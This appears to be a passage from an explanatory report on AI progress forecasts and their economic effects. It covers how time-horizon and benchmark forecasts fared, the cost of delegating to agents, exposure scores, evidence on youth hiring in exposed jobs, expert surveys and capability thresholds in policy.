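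Forecasters who accept METR's result still disagree about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra, who takes the possibility of very rapid progress seriously, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. If AI's share of the increase is well below 80%, the speed-up from AI could be much closer to the August simulation's forecast.

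### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of agent performance have been both too high and too low. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. They extended the trend in models' ratings from head-to-head comparisons, then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. The best published score in December 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast, and agents passed 87% within the next six months. This was a good result for a forecast made ten months ahead, although the forecast could not have been more than 13 points too low, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

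Forecasts of time horizons have mostly been too low. In an informal poll late in 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave on average a 68% chance that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, which implies a median of about 22 hours. The longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about 10 hours by the end of 2026, so the staff expected faster growth than the long-run trend. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, their forecast was still too low. They did foresee a measurement problem, giving only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

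Cotra's forecast went out of date faster. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. Todd's projection lies between her two forecasts, so if it is correct, her January forecast was too low and her revised guess was too high.

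Cotra's January forecast of 169 for the Epoch index at the end of the year may turn out much better. In August, the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by the end of December. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right on one scale and far off on another, even when both summarise the same models. Cotra's errors also do not show a general tendency to underestimate AI. Her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

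The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario with coding automation in early 2026 and superhuman AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published it, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario was not a firm prediction for 2027.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It considered the part about coding automation very accurate. The scenario's biggest quantitative error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The scenario also predicted that China's government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. Neither seemed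 to have happened. The group was grading its own work and had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the 70–90% range is only a rough guide.

At that point, AI's contribution to research speed was one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, using METR's figures, the group calculated that this contribution was five months ahead. Most of the change came from better information about one company, not from progress between August and November. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal records that agents are far behind the scenario in the length of task they can do. Both can be true if agents help researchers a great deal but can't reliably finish long tasks by themselves.

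The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027* had, because of improvements to the simulation. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task suite and results for newer models. By August it was November 2027. If the automated coder arrives in 2027, the December revision was a mistake, but if it arrives around 2030, the original simulation was too fast and the latest changes were an overreaction.

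Lifland's record shows how hard it is to correct for such errors by judgment. In 2025 the simulation gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better answer, but by November he expected an even more capable system in 2027. The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised METR's team, who were closer to the evidence and had not expected to find a substantial one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

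Better benchmark forecasts would resolve only part of the disagreement about when AI will match people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades if they think benchmarks capture little of what it requires. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI will take several decades.

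## From performance to economic and social effects

Better agents change an economy only if someone finds them worth using, and the size of the change depends on how the rest of the work adjusts. Economists estimate the change by starting with the cost of a single task and moving on to whole jobs and occupations. Researchers can now partly test these estimates against payroll records.

### When delegating a task pays

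Suppose a person can do a task for $400. An agent attempts it for $10, and a person spends $100 worth of time checking the result and redoes the task if the agent failed. With a success rate of p, the expected cost of delegating, in dollars, is

10 + 100 + (1 − p) × 400

This is less than $400 if p is above 27.5%, so an agent that fails most of the time can still save money, as long as the checker catches every failure.

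In practice, checkers miss some. Let H be the cost of human work, A the cost of the agent, C the cost of checking, d the share of failures that the checker detects, and L the loss from each failure that nobody detects. Delegation pays if

p > 1 − (H − A − C) / [d × H + (1 − d) × L]

If the checker misses 10% of failures and each missed failure costs $10,000, the average failure costs 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,360. The agent then has to succeed about 79% of the time.

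| Situation | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| Checker catches every failure | 27.5% |
| Checker misses 1%, at $10,000 each | 42% |
| Checker misses 10%, at $10,000 each | 79% |
| The same, but checking costs $300 | 93% |
| Nobody checks | 96% |

Catching an agent's failures can matter more than raising its success rate. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of its failures, the average task costs $382. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut that to $246, while keeping it at 80% and catching 99% of failures would cut it to $209. A developer might therefore help customers more by making errors easy to spot than by halving their number, but a benchmark's success rate wouldn't show the improvement.

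The assumed cost of checking is realistic for some office work, since reviewing a GDPval task took about a quarter as long as doing it. The other figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out human mistakes. If people make a $10,000 mistake on 2% of tasks, human work costs an average of $600 per task, and the agent needs a success rate of only 68%.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (*Delegation and Verification under AI*, 2026) analyse a more general version, in which the worker decides how much to delegate and how thoroughly to check. More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. They prove that it is nearly always best to delegate either everything or nothing, so a small difference in checking skill can reverse the decision. With the numbers above and an agent that succeeds 79% of the time, someone who catches 91% of failures should delegate, and someone who catches 89%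 should do the work by hand.

A worker's interests can also differ from the employer's. Suppose the worker bears the full cost of the time spent but only a tenth of the loss from a missed failure. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, checking costs the worker slightly less than not checking ($202 a task instead of $210), and the company's cost is $382. If the agent improves to 95%, not checking costs the worker less ($60 instead of $133), so the worker stops checking and the company's cost rises to $510, although nobody has acted irrationally. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen in their model, but not how common it is in real workplaces.

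*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow. Computing power makes automation cheaper, while checking becomes more expensive as tasks get longer, feedback slows and qualified reviewers become scarce. In the example, making the agent free would lower the required success rate only from 79% to 78%, but tripling the cost of checking would raise it to 93%. Companies may respond by deploying agents without checking their work.

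### From a task to a job

Most jobs combine work that agents can speed up with work that they can't. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the effect on the whole. If a share f of the working time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If 60% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast.

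The calculation should also include the time spent checking. If checking takes a quarter of the time the work used to take, that 60% of the job becomes only about 2.9 times as fast, and the whole job 1.6 times as fast. METR points out that a time horizon doesn't provide these numbers. To estimate a speed-up from a horizon, researchers need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing by hand when an agent with a given horizon helps with a task of a given length. Collecting this data requires screen recordings or detailed logs.

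Speeding up work doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people become 2.2 times as fast, 46 of them can produce what all 100 did. If lower prices lead customers to buy twice as much, the employer needs 91 people, and if they buy three times as much, it needs 137. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

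### Exposure estimates

To extend this reasoning to a whole economy, researchers estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), by a team led by OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. People and GPT-4 judged whether a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

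These figures sound more dramatic than they are. If half of a job's tasks are exposed, all tasks take equally long and AI halves the time the exposed ones take, the job becomes only a third faster. The scores also don't measure whether employers adopt the technology, how they reorganise the work or whether demand grows. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents a newer index, warns that people may read exposure as a forecast of lost jobs and use it to justify decisions about individual workers. Anthropic notes that a prominent earlier estimate classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but that a decade later employment in most of them was still growing healthily.

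The ratings are unstable. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others that used three newer models to rate exposure under the 2023 rules and found that the average differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. In another study, different sets of exposure scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. No single set predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. A policymaker who relies on one index may therefore reach conclusions that depend largely on which index was chosen.

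Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth multiply exposure by other uncertain quantities. Suppose 20% of all work is exposed, a quarter of that is worth automating, and automation cuts the cost of the automated work by 15%. The total saving is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75%. If three quarters is worth automating and the cost falls by 40%, the total saving is 6%, eight times as much from the same exposure. Published estimates differ even more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. Acemoglu assumes that most exposed tasks are of low value or that AI can't yet do them reliably.

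### Young workers in exposed jobs

If exposure predicts displacement, employment should have fallen in exposed occupations relative to others. The best-known test is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and now includes data to June 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using the 2023 scores.

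They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of jobs grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

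The first version's figure of 13% came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the newer and simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people were not leaving those jobs more often. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to take over tasks, and did not appear where they use it mainly to assist them.

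Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. To test other explanations, they compared employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap | 95% interval |
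|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to 3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because something other than AI hurt occupations that employ many graduates. But AI may also replace the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

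Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) dispute the timing in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each occupation would claim benefits. In AI-exposed occupations, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. Their model shows a large apparent effect of ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears when they include interest rates.

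This is strong evidence against blaming ChatGPT for the rise in claims, but weaker evidence about young people's hiring, because someone who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. This gap also opened before ChatGPT. Those job records end in December 2024, so we can't tell from them whether the more capable agents of 2025 and 2026 made a difference. Interest rates alone can't easily explain why the gap in the ADP data has kept widening since rates peaked.

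Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied hiring in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, using 243 million matches between employers and employees and 407 million job advertisements, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly vanished. The two are hard to separate because the same desk jobs tend to be exposed to both. When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute the effect to whichever one the researchers measured better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same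 remote-work measure and found only a slightly smaller gap, but they studied employment at ADP's clients, not the junior share of hires.

US government records support the basic pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT, which suggests either that employers were acting on expectations or that something else happened at the same time.

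A hiring gap need not raise unemployment, because young people can take other jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

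Results from other countries are mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed (Bertheau, 2026, *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?*). Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But the EU agency Eurofound found that hiring in occupations that use AI heavily had slowed about equally for people under 30 and for those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound used a wider age group than the German study and measured actual use of AI instead of exposure, so the two results don't directly conflict.

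In Canada, the pattern is the opposite. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should be a more direct test than comparing occupations. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found a similar decline among young workers but no link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that firms with intensive AI use did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. These results are evidence against the simple explanation that firms using AI replace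 junior workers with it. They don't rule out an effect, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and firms without it may stop hiring in anticipation.

Exposure scores have been moderately good at identifying where entry-level hiring would weaken in the US, France and Germany, but poor at predicting total employment. Nobody has yet shown how much of that weakening is due to AI.

### What expert panels expect

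Past data can't settle how much the economy will change as agents become more capable, so some researchers ask experts for numerical forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such survey on economic effects. Karger and colleagues report the answers of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average and forecast GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation and wealth inequality for 2030 and 2050.

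Economists and superforecasters also gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were more sceptical, giving 45% to slow progress and 13% to rapid progress.

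The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in the last column.

| Group (number answering) | All scenarios | Rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts (47) | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters (35) | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public (261) | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

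An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy remained even when participants assumed the same AI capabilities. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, better benchmarks and longer time horizons will do little to resolve disagreement among economists, because the dispute is about adoption, bottlenecks and demand.

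Some of the scenario probabilities already look dated. Benjamin Todd projects that the best agents of late 2026 will have a 50% time horizon of 30 to 40 hours, which would put them beyond the software part of the slow scenario four years early. The scenario as a whole isn't obsolete, because it also covers robots and requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. The institute's other large survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has become outdated faster. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

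A smaller pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute examined the link from AI research to society. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would accelerate threefold, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups.

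The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about what would follow. The study asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for the four events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but left a wide gap. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. The medians are fragile because the study had 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But the larger survey of economists found a similar pattern, so the pattern is more credible than the individual numbers.

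### Thresholds and warnings

Companies and governments can't wait for economists to agree, so some choose a measured level of capability in advance and commit to acting when AI reaches it. The pilot study suggests that reaching that level is most useful as a warning if people who disagree now would interpret it in the same way. Participants said they would learn little from strong scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. A result on month-long projects would have changed the superforecasters' minds.

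It also has to come early enough. If safeguards must be ready when agents reach a time horizon of T, preparing them takes L months, and the horizon doubles every D months, the warning level should be

W = T / 2^(L/D)

If T is 40 hours, preparation takes six months and the horizon doubles every four months, the warning level is about 14 hours. If measurements can be too low by a factor of two, the warning level should be 7 hours. A warning level may therefore seem far too cautious when a company sets it and still leave barely enough time to prepare.

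Anthropic, for example, has committed to having stronger security and monitoring ready once research goes twice as fast. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 shows how uncertain an estimate of that speedup can be. A company can use the delegation calculation to decide when to act despite this uncertainty. If unnecessary precautions would cost $1 million and failing to take necessary ones would cost $10 million, the company should act once the probability of having crossed the threshold exceeds about 9% (1 in 11). Waiting until the probability exceeds 50% makes sense only if both mistakes would cost about the same.

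The European Union has written capability measurements into law. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk by default if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test for and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Computing power is easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements made after training, such as a better scaffold. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below that level, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex sets no threshold for any of these. This protects the rule from saturated benchmarks and from developers who train for a particular test, but developers can't tell from their own results whether the Commission will designate their models.
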